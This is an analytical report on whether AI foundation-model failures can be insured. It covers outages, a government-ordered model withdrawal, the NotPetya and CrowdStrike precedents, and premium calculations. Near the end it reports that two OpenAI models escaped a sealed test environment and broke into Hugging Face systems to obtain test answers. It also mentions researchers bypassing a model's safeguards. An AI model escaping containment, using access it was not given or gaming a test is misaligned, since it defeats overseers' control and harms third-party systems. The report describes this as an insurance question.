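Outages are much easier to date, which matters a great deal to a claim. At 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on June 9, 2025, a routine operating-system update began cutting many of OpenAI's servers off from their network. OpenAI reported that error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The worst period ran from 2 to 8 a.m. Pacific time (10 a.m. to 4 p.m. in London). The major models on the API were fully working by 9:40 a.m. Pacific time, and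 the rest of the API by 12:30 p.m. ChatGPT took until 3 p.m., more than 15 hours after the outage began.

Take a deployer that relied on the API and had contingent business interruption cover with an eight-hour waiting period. What it could claim for depends on when the clock started:

- If it started with the first fault at 11:36 p.m., the waiting period ended at 7:36 a.m., and the insurer could owe up to about five hours of lost profit.
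- If it started at 2 a.m., when the worst period began, the waiting period ended at 10 a.m., twenty minutes after the major models had recovered.
- If the policy required a complete interruption, the clock never started, because even at the worst point three out of four API requests succeeded.

Partial failures also tend to do less damage than their length suggests, because software can retry failed requests. If failures were independent, software that tried each request up to four times would have failed only 0.4% of the time at the peak. Failures in a real outage are unlikely to be fully independent, since a retry may reach the same broken servers, but retrying would still have helped many deployers.

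Most outages are far shorter. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) records a 78-minute outage on April 28, 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that disruptions at three providers overlapped on September 3, 2026. A routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT for about 34 minutes, and a second period of errors came later. An infrastructure problem disrupted Claude the same morning. Some services of Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, were down for about three and a half hours.

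That morning, a deployer could have switched from one provider to another and found the second one failing too. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners," which suggests that other companies depended on the same site. But no public information confirms that the three providers' outages had a common cause. All the reported outages lasted well under eight hours, a typical waiting period in insurance policies, so deployers with such a waiting period would have borne the losses themselves.

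The outage of Amazon's cloud service on October 20, 2025, which lasted up to 12 hours, gives a rough idea of what insurers pay when a failure lasts longer. The Casualty Actuarial Society cites an estimate by CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, that the outage affected over 70,000 organizations and cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million. That comes to between about $540 and $8,300 per organization. The insurance industry as a whole can manage even the upper figure, but the fifteenfold range shows how uncertain the eventual claims were. No comparable estimate or insured loss has come to light for the outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

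### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organizations for defensive security work.

The order came three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers. The order barred access by all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models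 running.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding, because less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The withdrawal followed from a judgment about national security, so even perfect records of every server fault and software bug at Anthropic would have given an insurer no basis for estimating the probability of the withdrawal.

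Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a first group of US organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services the next day. Customers who bought the model through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait longer, though Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to restore their access as quickly as possible.

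Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." The model had been on the market for three days, so this figure is better read as the number of people who could use it than the number who depended on it. The Next Web reported that developers who had been evaluating it for their products went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models. It called the downgrade significant for coding-heavy work. The software company Cosmic automatically moved its customers' work from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, with "zero downtime" according to its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. Cosmic was advertising its own product, but the claim is plausible because Opus 4.8 was available throughout.

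Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days, so an eight-hour waiting period would not have prevented a claim this time. The obstacle would have been the trigger, because contingent business interruption cover usually requires a failure of the supplier's systems. Anthropic's systems worked, and the company turned the models off on purpose to obey the law. A few policies might define failure broadly enough to include that, but many cyber policies also exclude some government actions, such as seizure.

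Claims from the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that civil authority cover would not have helped either, even though a government order caused the loss. Crowell & Moring's *Insurers' COVID-19 Notepad* (2021) describes a ruling against a practice that had claimed for income lost under closure orders. The court held that the presence of the virus was not damage, and that the practice could still operate as an essential business. A deployer would have faced both objections in 2026, because the order involved no physical damage and the deployer could have kept working with another model.

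A substitute also makes any covered loss much smaller, because business interruption insurance pays only the difference between the profit a firm made and the profit it would otherwise have made. Suppose 1,000 software firms each earn $50,000 a day with the withdrawn model. If switching to a weaker model reduces their profit by 2%, each loses $1,000 a day, and together they lose $18 million over 18 days. If they have no substitute and cannot work at all, they lose $900 million over the same period.

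A client might have brought a professional liability claim against a firm that delivered work late, but such claims were unlikely because few firms could have made commitments that depended on a model released three days earlier.

Deployers probably bore most of whatever losses the withdrawal caused. In the CyberCube study *Machine State of Mind*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum warn that a company whose use of AI harms only itself may have no cover for the damage. They place the loss of a model, whether through an outage or a government order, in a separate family of insurance events. They use the withdrawal as their example but give no loss figure. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now, so newer AI policies may not fill the gap.

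No insured loss from the withdrawal has come to light either. This is only weak evidence that deployers lost little, because uninsured losses don't appear in insurers' claims records.

The withdrawal showed that a political decision can remove a model from all its users within hours. It caused no known catastrophe, largely because the model was new and its predecessors were still available. Cosmic's automatic switch chooses the best remaining model from the same provider, which works when a government withdraws one model but not when it acts against the whole company. Such an action is conceivable, since the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, and Bove described possible further shutdowns as a threat to the company's plans to go public. If an order covered all of a provider's models after businesses had relied on them for years, many deployers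 would need a substitute from another company, and those without one could lose most of their income until they found it.

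## NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage as precedents in software

Failures in ordinary software have halted thousands of businesses at once, which no AI failure has yet done. The two best documented are NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, and a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024. Insurers paid for part of the losses from both, and the amount depended heavily on which of the victims' policies applied and how high the limits were.

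### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya began with a program that the Ukrainian government required vendors in the country to use for tax reporting. Multinational companies with Ukrainian subsidiaries therefore had the program too. Attackers broke into the firm that made it and hid malware in the program's updates, which customers' computers downloaded automatically. On June 27, 2017, the malware began scrambling data, first in Ukraine and then across companies' worldwide networks. Its purpose was to paralyze computers, although it displayed a ransom demand.

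According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the NotPetya malware infected about 10,000 of the drug company Merck's machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia.

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly. The companies reported about $1.8 billion in total costs, with the largest at Merck ($670 million), FedEx ($400 million) and the shipping company Maersk ($300 million). Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but it still handled 80% of its usual volume, mostly by hand. The advertising group WPP lost only $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully connected to one another.

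The customers of these eight companies lost an estimated $7.3 billion, four times what the companies themselves lost. The researchers calculated this by comparing the customers' profits with those of similar firms that had no affected supplier. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Even an insurer that knew exactly which of its policyholders used the tax program would have missed most of this damage. Insurers could similarly miss losses among the clients of deployers whose model fails.

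### Who paid for it

Estimates of NotPetya's total cost center on $10 billion. *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, published in 2019 by the insurance data firm Verisk, put the insured part at more than $3 billion. WannaCry, another 2017 outbreak, caused about $4 billion in damage but cost insurers only $50–60 million. Verisk attributed the difference largely to the victims. NotPetya struck big companies with big property policies. Just two of them accounted for over 80% of the insured loss, and without them it would have been about as large as the insured loss from a severe hailstorm in a single US state.

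About 85% of the insured loss from NotPetya fell on property policies under silent coverage, meaning that the policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded cyberattacks. According to the trade publication Artemis, affirmative cyber cover accounted for just over $300 million. The insurers who had priced the risk of a cyberattack therefore paid about a tenth of the total.

Artemis attributed roughly $2 billion of the insured loss to Merck, with $1.75 billion from silent coverage and $250 million from its cyber policy. The $1.75 billion equals the combined limits of Merck's property policies, so the estimate probably assumed that Merck would use up all its cover. Merck's claim was about $1.4 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024), so the final insured loss may be lower than the published totals.

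Calling Merck's policies "silent" is also slightly misleading, because they expressly counted the corruption of computer data as physical damage. The insurers had therefore agreed to cover damaged data, though they probably did not expect tens of thousands of machines to fail in one afternoon.

Some claims took years to appear. In 2019, FedEx shareholders sued over the NotPetya attack, raising the prospect of claims on the liability policies that protect company directors. Verisk calculated that the industry's total insured loss would rise by more than 30% if it came to include FedEx's whole loss, by then about $1 billion.

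### The fight over war exclusions

Merck's 26 property policies covered all risks that they did not exclude. They excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. A consultant for the insurers concluded that people acting for Russia had very likely carried out the NotPetya attack, and in August 2018 most of the insurers refused to pay.

The courts sided with Merck. An insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and the appellate judges held that this one required a clear connection to war or at least to a military action or objective. They found no such connection in an attack on a maker of accounting software. One precedent they cited was a 1922 case about two ships that collided in a wartime convoy. The war was the reason for the convoy, but bad navigation caused the collision, so the war-risk policy did not pay. The trial judge had also said that the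 insurers knew about cyberattacks by governments and had not changed their wording.

By then many insurers had settled, and about $700 million remained in dispute. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear their appeal. The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich over a $100 million claim for 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops. They settled on undisclosed terms, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. The news came in October 2022, on the day their trial was due to close (Wood 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*).

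Merck took six and a half years to fully resolve its claim. It had the money to wait, but a small firm that had lost its income might have gone bankrupt long before the courts ruled on the meaning of "warlike".

### The end of silent cyber cover

Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, ordered its underwriters to explicitly cover or exclude cyber losses in every policy, starting with property policies that began on or after January 1, 2020 (Lloyd's, 2019). The rule applied to accidents as well as attacks. Where local law prevented a change in wording, Lloyd's expected underwriters to count the policy as covering cyber losses when adding up their exposure. The final stage came in July 2021 (Lloyd's, *Non Affirmative cyber*, 2022).

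The change made policies clearer, but it could also leave businesses with much less cover. Merck had seven times as much property cover as it appears to have collected on its cyber policy. If its property insurers had chosen to exclude cyber losses, Merck could have claimed only on the smaller cyber policy. Insurers now have to make the same choice about AI losses in policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude them.

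Lloyd's then turned to attacks by governments. In *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), Lloyd's sorted the clauses in cyber policies into seven types and barred the least restrictive ones. The main types that remain would treat an attack like NotPetya differently:

| Clause | State-backed attacks it excludes | Likely result for computers in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | All of them | No cover |
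| Type 2 | Those in a war, and those that significantly impair a state | No cover if the attack significantly impaired Ukraine |
| Type 3 | As type 2, but it covers losses outside the impaired state if the attack was not part of a war | Cover, unless the attack was part of a war |

All three depend on proof that a government was behind the attack. Merck and its insurers disagreed about whether one was, and the courts decided the case without resolving that question. A court applying the new clauses might have to resolve it.

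### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 18, 2024 (July 19 in much of the world), the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed many of the computers running its software. No attack was involved. The trade publication CRN reported Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The damage was large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services, including airlines and hospitals. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) stresses that this "was not a Microsoft incident," although the computers that crashed were running Microsoft's operating system. A company could be exposed to CrowdStrike without thinking of it as an important supplier.

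Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives the best-known loss figure. Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, counted direct losses at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Affected companies lost an average of $44 million, which implies that only about a quarter of the 500 were affected. Average losses by industry ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Healthcare companies lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

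Several firms estimated the insured loss within about two weeks:

| Estimate by | What it covers | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker | Insured losses overall | $300 million to $1 billion |
| CyberCube, a modeling firm | Insured losses worldwide | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Parametrix | The 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
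| Coalition, a cyber insurer | The US cyber insurance market | At most $960 million |

The first two figures come from Fortune (2024) and Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). Coalition's figure comes from Zywave's *Modelers predict insured losses of $400M to $1.5B for CrowdStrike outage* (2024). They are all forecasts, and no later total of the claims insurers paid has been found.

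CyberCube thought the CrowdStrike outage might be the largest loss in the history of cyber insurance. NotPetya cost insurers at least twice as much, but most of that cost fell on property insurers.

### Why insurers paid so little

Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10–20% of the largest companies' losses, because large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and their policy limits are low compared with what an outage can cost. If every company bears the first $10 million and has a limit of $25 million, an airline that loses $143 million collects $25 million, or 17% of its loss, while a manufacturer that loses $6 million collects nothing.

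Waiting periods further reduced insured losses because many companies recovered quickly. United Airlines, for example, said late on the Friday of the outage that most of its systems were working again. A cyber policy that covered only attacks would have paid nothing.

Many of the businesses affected had no cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy, and that insured businesses recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach. They also estimate US losses from the CrowdStrike outage at tens of billions of dollars, far more than the $5.4 billion for the largest companies. If the true figure was $20 billion, insurers paid less than 8% of it, even by CyberCube's highest estimate.

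The businesses could not recover much from CrowdStrike either. It offered its customers about $60 million in credits, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. That is roughly 1% of what the largest companies alone lost.

Low payouts kept the CrowdStrike outage manageable for insurers. Beazley, a major cyber insurer, left its financial guidance unchanged. But the features that protected insurers also left most of the loss with the affected businesses.

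### How cyber insurers model accumulation

Cyber insurers cannot estimate the largest losses from past claims alone, because there are too few of them. Verisk counted twelve cyber events in twenty years that caused at least $500 million in damage, and only WannaCry and NotPetya led to meaningful insured losses. Insurers therefore use scenarios, in roughly these steps:

1. Map which policyholders rely on which cloud companies, software and other suppliers.
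2. Choose an event, such as the failure of a large cloud company for three days.
3. Estimate how many policyholders it would affect and how much each would lose.
4. Apply the waiting period, deductible and limit of every policy, and add up what the insurer would owe.
5. Assign the event a probability, and compare the loss with the insurer's capital and reinsurance.

The third step depends heavily on assumptions. The fourth is mostly arithmetic if the insurer has good records, and the fifth is often little more than an educated guess.

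In 2017, Lloyd's and the modeling firm Cyence published two scenarios of widespread cyber losses, which the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck summarizes. In the scenario in which a cloud provider fails, insured losses range from $620 million for a large event to $8.1 billion for an extreme one. Economic losses could range from $15.6 billion to $121.4 billion, depending on which organizations the failure hits and how long it lasts. CyberCube estimated that the October 2025 outage of Amazon's cloud would cost insurers at most $581 million, slightly less than the scenario's "large" event.

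The other scenario, a flaw in widely used software, allows a rough comparison with NotPetya. In that scenario, a large event would cause $9.7 billion in economic losses and $762 million in insured losses. NotPetya caused about the same economic loss but around four times the insured loss. The difference in insured losses is close to the amount that property insurers bore through silent coverage. A scenario can estimate economic losses well and still badly underestimate claims if it leaves out policies that would pay.

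AI makes the first step harder, because an insurer may not know which foundation model a policyholder's software uses.

### AI-enabled hacking

The arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 raised the risk even for businesses that use no AI. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Trout and colleagues note that some of these flaws had survived decades of expert review. Anthropic at first restricted access to give defenders time to patch their systems.

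If unrelated break-ins became more common, insurers could raise premiums and still pool the risk. The danger comes from attacks on a flaw that many policyholders share.

The number of simultaneous claims from a software flaw depends heavily on how quickly attackers exploit it and how quickly policyholders install the fix. Suppose 10,000 policyholders run the same program and install the fix for a newly announced flaw at a steady rate over 30 days. If attackers need 25 days to develop a working attack, about 1,700 policyholders are still exposed when it arrives. If AI cuts that to five days, about 8,300 are still exposed, so the possible number of simultaneous claims from the same flaw rises fivefold. But if AI also helped everyone install the fix within six days, the number exposed on day five would fall back to about 1,700.

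Insurance Journal's opinion piece *The AI Boom* (2026) similarly argues that AI shortens the delay between the discovery of a flaw and the damage, leaving businesses less time to protect themselves and insurers less time to set prices. It predicts higher premiums, stricter policy wording and some risks that insurers will no longer cover.

Insurers competing for customers were cutting cyber insurance prices in 2026, even though Lloyd's described the risk as increasingly uncertain. Lloyd's rated the adequacy of cyber prices as "Marginal" and their outlook as "Rapid Weakening," according to Reinsurance News' *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*. It also warned that it was not always clear whether underwriters intended cyber policies to cover liability to third parties.

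Financial regulators have been more openly worried. Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) reports that 50% of the market participants surveyed for the US Federal Reserve's spring 2026 stability report named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 30% six months earlier. The survey had only about 20 respondents, so the increase amounts to roughly four people. Respondents' concerns included high share prices and debt-financed data centers as well as cyberattacks.

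The stronger warning came from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. In August 2026 he told G20 finance ministers that the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk was the most immediate threat to the global financial system. He reasoned, much as an insurer would, that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while banks everywhere depend on a few cloud and technology companies. He did not estimate losses, and no cyber modeling firm's figure for a wave of AI-enabled attacks has come to light.

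An incident in July 2026 raised a separate problem for policy wording. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test they were taking. No one had told them to. One clause in Merck's policies covered computer failures only if they resulted from "a malicious act directed at" Merck. A court could reasonably doubt whether a model looking for test answers acts with malice, and an insurer might refuse a claim on that ground.

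### How far the comparison holds

Cyber insurance has survived several events with a shared cause and now brings in about $16 billion in yearly premiums. When ransomware claims surged in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised prices sharply, and many began to require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurance to follow a similar path for what they call "normal" catastrophes, those below $50 billion, such as the CrowdStrike outage, though they expect only limited cover for them.

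A failed AI model may be easier to repair than failed software. Maersk had to rebuild its computers one by one after NotPetya, but a provider can restore an older version of its model for all customers at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. The total loss from a simple outage could therefore be smaller than the loss from NotPetya or the CrowdStrike outage.

Businesses knew within hours that they needed to act on NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage, whereas a model's plausible mistakes can go unnoticed. Waiting periods, which helped protect insurers in the 2024 outage, do not limit a professional liability claim over such mistakes.

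The record also covers a narrow range of severity. NotPetya left the banks unharmed, so they could lend to companies short of cash. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) warns that the damage could have been much worse if the malware had hit the banks too. CyberCube said losses from the CrowdStrike outage were far below those for which leading insurers hold capital. Cyber insurers have shown that they can pay for events of about $1 billion, but they have not yet paid for one several times as large.

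The extreme cloud scenario would cost insurers $8.1 billion, or about half of current annual cyber premiums. Insurers pass roughly half of those premiums to reinsurers and a little of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. If losses were split in the same proportion as premiums, reinsurers would owe about $4 billion. A reinsurer that also covered AI policies could owe money on those too, because many AI systems would have been running on the failed cloud.

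## A foundation model failure tested against the insurability criteria

No insurer has yet had to pay for a severe failure of a foundation model, so judgments about whether such a failure is insurable rest on argument. Jia and colleagues applied Berliner's insurability criteria to generative AI in general in October 2025. Leung and colleagues applied them to eight separate AI risks in a paper they revised in June 2026, and concluded that only dependence on a few providers creates a new kind of insurability problem.

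### What the studies did

Jia and colleagues, writing for an association of insurance company chief executives, surveyed corporate insurance buyers and graded generative AI on all nine criteria. Their three-step scale ran from minimal challenges to a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. Only actuarial criteria received the worst grade.

They worried most that nobody can systematically validate what a generative system produces, that there is little data on past losses, and that insurers struggle to check how carefully a customer manages its AI. They thought older AI systems, built for narrow tasks such as prediction or classification, were much easier to insure.

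This approach puts a chatbot's libel and a fault at a provider in one category, so it cannot show which losses an insurer should refuse. The variety of AI uses limits how many businesses a single fault can hurt, although it also makes past losses a poorer guide to future ones. The approach treats this variety only as a drawback, because it prevents insurers from building large pools of similar risks. The paper presents its assessment as conceptual and as a basis for discussion.

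Leung and colleagues examined what insurers sell by pairing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position. Only 461 had any position, and 53% of those were affirmative. The researchers treat that share as an upper bound because the coders used public materials, including marketing pages, and had no claims data. They found no product that publicly covers losses adding up across many insurers because of one provider.

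They judged insurability in a separate and much smaller exercise, testing eight of the threats against six criteria. Hallucination and model drift passed all six, while provider concentration failed three. Hallucination is when a model presents false statements as fact, and model drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes from what the model's training data describes.

| Criterion | Generative AI in general (Jia and colleagues) | Provider concentration (Leung and colleagues) |
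|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Hard to assess without systematic validation | Met |
| Assessable probability and size | Frequency hard to estimate now, but enough losses likely in the medium term; average loss potentially high | Partly met |
| Independence | No separate grade, but losses more correlated than for traditional risks | Fails |
| Maximum loss | Potentially very large, possibly systemic | Fails |
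| Affordable premium | Under pressure, especially for small businesses | Fails |
| Useful policy limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high ones | No separate grade |
| Intentional acts and unequal knowledge | Customers may neglect safeguards, and riskier ones may seek more cover | Met, because deployers do not control the provider |
| Public policy and law | Some cover may conflict with social norms, and the law is unsettled | No separate grade |

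### Where the verdict holds

Leung and colleagues are right that a provider event violates independence. They also treat hallucinations as largely independent from one deployment to the next, but this is less certain, because one of their own examples of a provider failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate on certain kinds of prompts. A client's claim over an invented court case would look the same whether it came from an isolated error or from such an update. Hallucinations can be treated as largely independent only while the error rate stays steady.

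An insurer that covers hallucinations but excludes provider failures therefore has to find out where each error came from. Trout and colleagues suggest that a claims adjuster might rerun the prompts on the foundation model alone, without the deployer's software, and check the deployer's instructions and data for other causes. This requires detailed logs, without which they consider the exclusion effectively unenforceable.

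Model drift's clean pass on the insurability criteria is also open to some doubt. Leung and colleagues cite their companion paper, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, which matched the same 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven insurance products claimed to cover drift, but the paper found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be hard to notice and therefore rarely reported, but insurers can hardly have learned its cost from public records.

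An insurer owes no more than the sum of its policy limits, a ceiling that Gomes derives formally for capped contracts. Leung and colleagues find that the maximum loss has no bound because the number of businesses relying on each model is large and growing, but this reasoning applies to the economic harm, not to the insurer's loss. For hallucination, they consider the maximum loss bounded by contract or claim limits. The same limits apply when the provider is at fault.

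The ceiling is useful only if the insurer can add up its policy limits, which silent coverage makes difficult. One deployer may also claim on several policies after the same event, and some liability policies pay legal defense costs on top of the limit. An insurer could meet the criterion if it grants AI cover expressly and keeps good records. Deployers and their clients would still bear any harm above the limits.

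Leung and colleagues also argue that a provider failure differs from a hurricane or a pandemic because it has no external trigger and no obvious scale of severity. The point about the trigger is weak, because a deployer and its insurer cannot prevent a provider's faulty update or a storm. Leung and colleagues rely on this themselves when they conclude that provider concentration meets the moral hazard criterion. The missing scale is a more serious difference, because engineers can estimate the damage to a roof from the wind speed, but no comparable measure of a faulty model predicts what an accountant will lose by using it.

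A foundation model failure does not fully meet even the moral hazard criterion. A deployer cannot stop its provider from failing, but it decides whether to pay for a standby model and human checks on the AI's work. Full insurance would weaken its incentive to do either. Insurers have ordinary remedies, such as making customers bear the first part of each loss.

### What the premium would be

The claim about affordability is the most important of the three, because a high enough premium can make up for losses not being independent. Leung and colleagues assert that a premium covering the correlated maximum loss would exceed what a buyer would plausibly pay, but they do not calculate that premium.

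In case B, 1,000 deployers hold $1 million policies and face a 0.2% yearly chance of a provider event that hits half of them. The insurer needs nearly $500 million of capital to survive that event. An 8% return on that capital adds about $40,000 per policy to an expected loss of $10,000. The premium is therefore about $50,000 before the insurer's expenses, or five times the expected loss.

The 8% is illustrative, and reinsurers have recently earned much more. Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) reports a half-year return on equity of 19.9%. Investors may not demand as much every year as they earned in a good one, but a required return of 20% would raise the premium to about $109,000.

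Few deployers would pay even $50,000 for $1 million of cover if they believed their chance of a loss was 1%. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, more than 90% of respondents said they needed cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. For a company that spends $100,000 a year on insurance, a 10% increase is $10,000, which would cover the expected loss but not the capital. The claim by Leung and colleagues is therefore plausible for this pool, but much less plausible if the assumptions change.

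| Change to the example | Expected loss per policy | Cost of capital per policy | Premium before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 limit on every claim | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| $100,000 limit on provider-event claims only | $9,100 | $4,000 | $13,100 |
| Event hits every deployer | $11,000 | $79,000 | $90,000 |
| Event hits 10% of deployers | $9,200 | $7,900 | $17,100 |
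| Event hits 5% of deployers | $9,100 | $4,000 | $13,100 |
| Nine unrelated risks of the same size share the capital | $10,000 | $4,000 | $14,000 |
| Capital covers only a 1-in-200 loss | $10,000 | $600 | $10,600 |

A lower limit on every claim leaves the premium at five times the expected loss, but a lower limit for provider events alone cuts the premium by almost three-quarters. The insurer still pays about 91% of the claims it would otherwise expect to pay. The customer gives up 90% of its protection against rare provider events and keeps all of its protection against ordinary errors. Leung and colleagues predict that insurers will adopt such limits, or exclude provider events altogether, before anyone sets up a public scheme.

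The share of deployers hit affects the premium just as much. If a fault damages only 5% of them, because the rest use the model for other tasks or catch the errors, the premium is about $13,000, which some customers might pay.

Diversification can also make the cover affordable. Suppose a reinsurer holds ten unrelated risks, such as earthquakes in different countries, and each has a 0.2% yearly chance of costing $500 million. Two would occur in the same year only about once in 5,600 years, so the reinsurer can back all ten with roughly the same $500 million of capital, and the premiums for each need to cover only a tenth of that capital's cost. A large reinsurer could therefore sell this cover for $14,000, while a specialist AI insurer would have to charge $50,000.

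The advantage disappears as AI cover grows. If 100,000 deployers bought the policy and relied on the same model, the provider event would cost $50 billion. Nine other risks of $500 million each would pay for little of the capital, so the cost per policy would return to nearly $40,000. Diversification also works less well if a failed model causes claims in the reinsurer's cyber and professional liability business at the same time.

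The most troubling case is the last row of the table, where an insurer that holds capital only for a 1-in-200 loss can charge $10,600 because the provider event is too rare to affect that measure. Its policy would sell well at that price, but the insurer could not pay if the event happened unless it had other money. A more careful competitor charging $50,000 would lose its customers. Competition can therefore leave deployers with fairly priced cover for ordinary errors but only apparent cover for the extreme loss.

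### The capital of the world's reinsurers

Reinsurers have more capital than ever. Beinsure's *Record Global Reinsurance Capacity Turns Capital into Growth Ahead of 2027* (2026) puts the worldwide total at $800 billion, while Intelligent Insurer's *Reinsurance capital set to hit record $705bn* gives a lower figure from the rating agency AM Best. Insurance Business expects January 2027 to be one of the best times in a decade to buy reinsurance. A general shortage of capital therefore does not explain why reinsurers avoid AI risk.

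| Insured loss | Amount | Share of reinsurers' capital |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, highest estimate | $1.5 billion | 0.2% |
| Lloyd's extreme scenario for a failed cloud provider | $8.1 billion | about 1% |
| US cyber loss expected once in 250 years, as Coalition estimated in 2023 | $30 billion | about 4% |
| Provider event with 100,000 deployers in the example | $50 billion | 6–7% |
| Provider event with 1 million deployers in the example | $500 billion | 63–71% |

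The percentages overstate the burden on reinsurers, because the insurers that sold the policies would keep part of each loss. But the same capital has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else reinsurers insure, so they can risk only a small part of it on any one event. Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay, and private markets to provide virtually no cover above $50 billion.

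If reinsurers were together willing to lose 5% of their capital, or $35–40 billion, to a single AI event, they could cover 70,000–80,000 deployers of one model at the example's average loss of $500,000 per deployer when the event happens. Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 affected about as many organizations but cost insurers at most about $8,300 for each. At that loss per organization, $35 billion would cover more than 4 million organizations.

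Reinsurers can therefore absorb the losses from a brief provider outage, even one that affects almost every business that uses AI. They could not absorb the losses from an event that caused a $500,000 claim at each of half a million businesses. Between these extremes, whether they could absorb the losses depends on how much each deployer loses and how many losses lead to valid claims, and insurers have little data on either.

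### The data and scenarios that insurers lack

Insurers have some of what they need to model a provider event. Providers publish records of their outages and explanations of the worst ones, and cyber insurers have modeled the failure of large cloud companies for years. Public databases list AI incidents, though Trout and colleagues note that these databases rarely, if ever, include exact costs.

Above all, insurers lack data on which companies depend on which AI models and related services. Trout and colleagues list gaps in data on model market shares, on the clouds, outside tools and data sources that AI agents rely on, and on how agents at different companies interact. An insurer can often check a customer's cyber defenses from the outside. AI is much harder to observe because it mostly sits inside individual companies, as Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine points out in a contribution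 to the Geneva Association study. Providers know which models their customers use, and Trout and colleagues propose that they share such records with insurers. The records could also show when a customer starts using AI for riskier work.

Insurers also lack quantified AI disaster scenarios. Trout and colleagues call for scenarios that define the event, trace how losses spread from one policy to another, estimate a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 loss and show how much capital it would consume. The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee has made similar calls.

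The brokers Aon and Gallagher Re have both warned of such losses, mostly in qualitative terms, and neither appears to have published an estimate of their probability. Leung and colleagues quote Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not easily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a provider's mistake.

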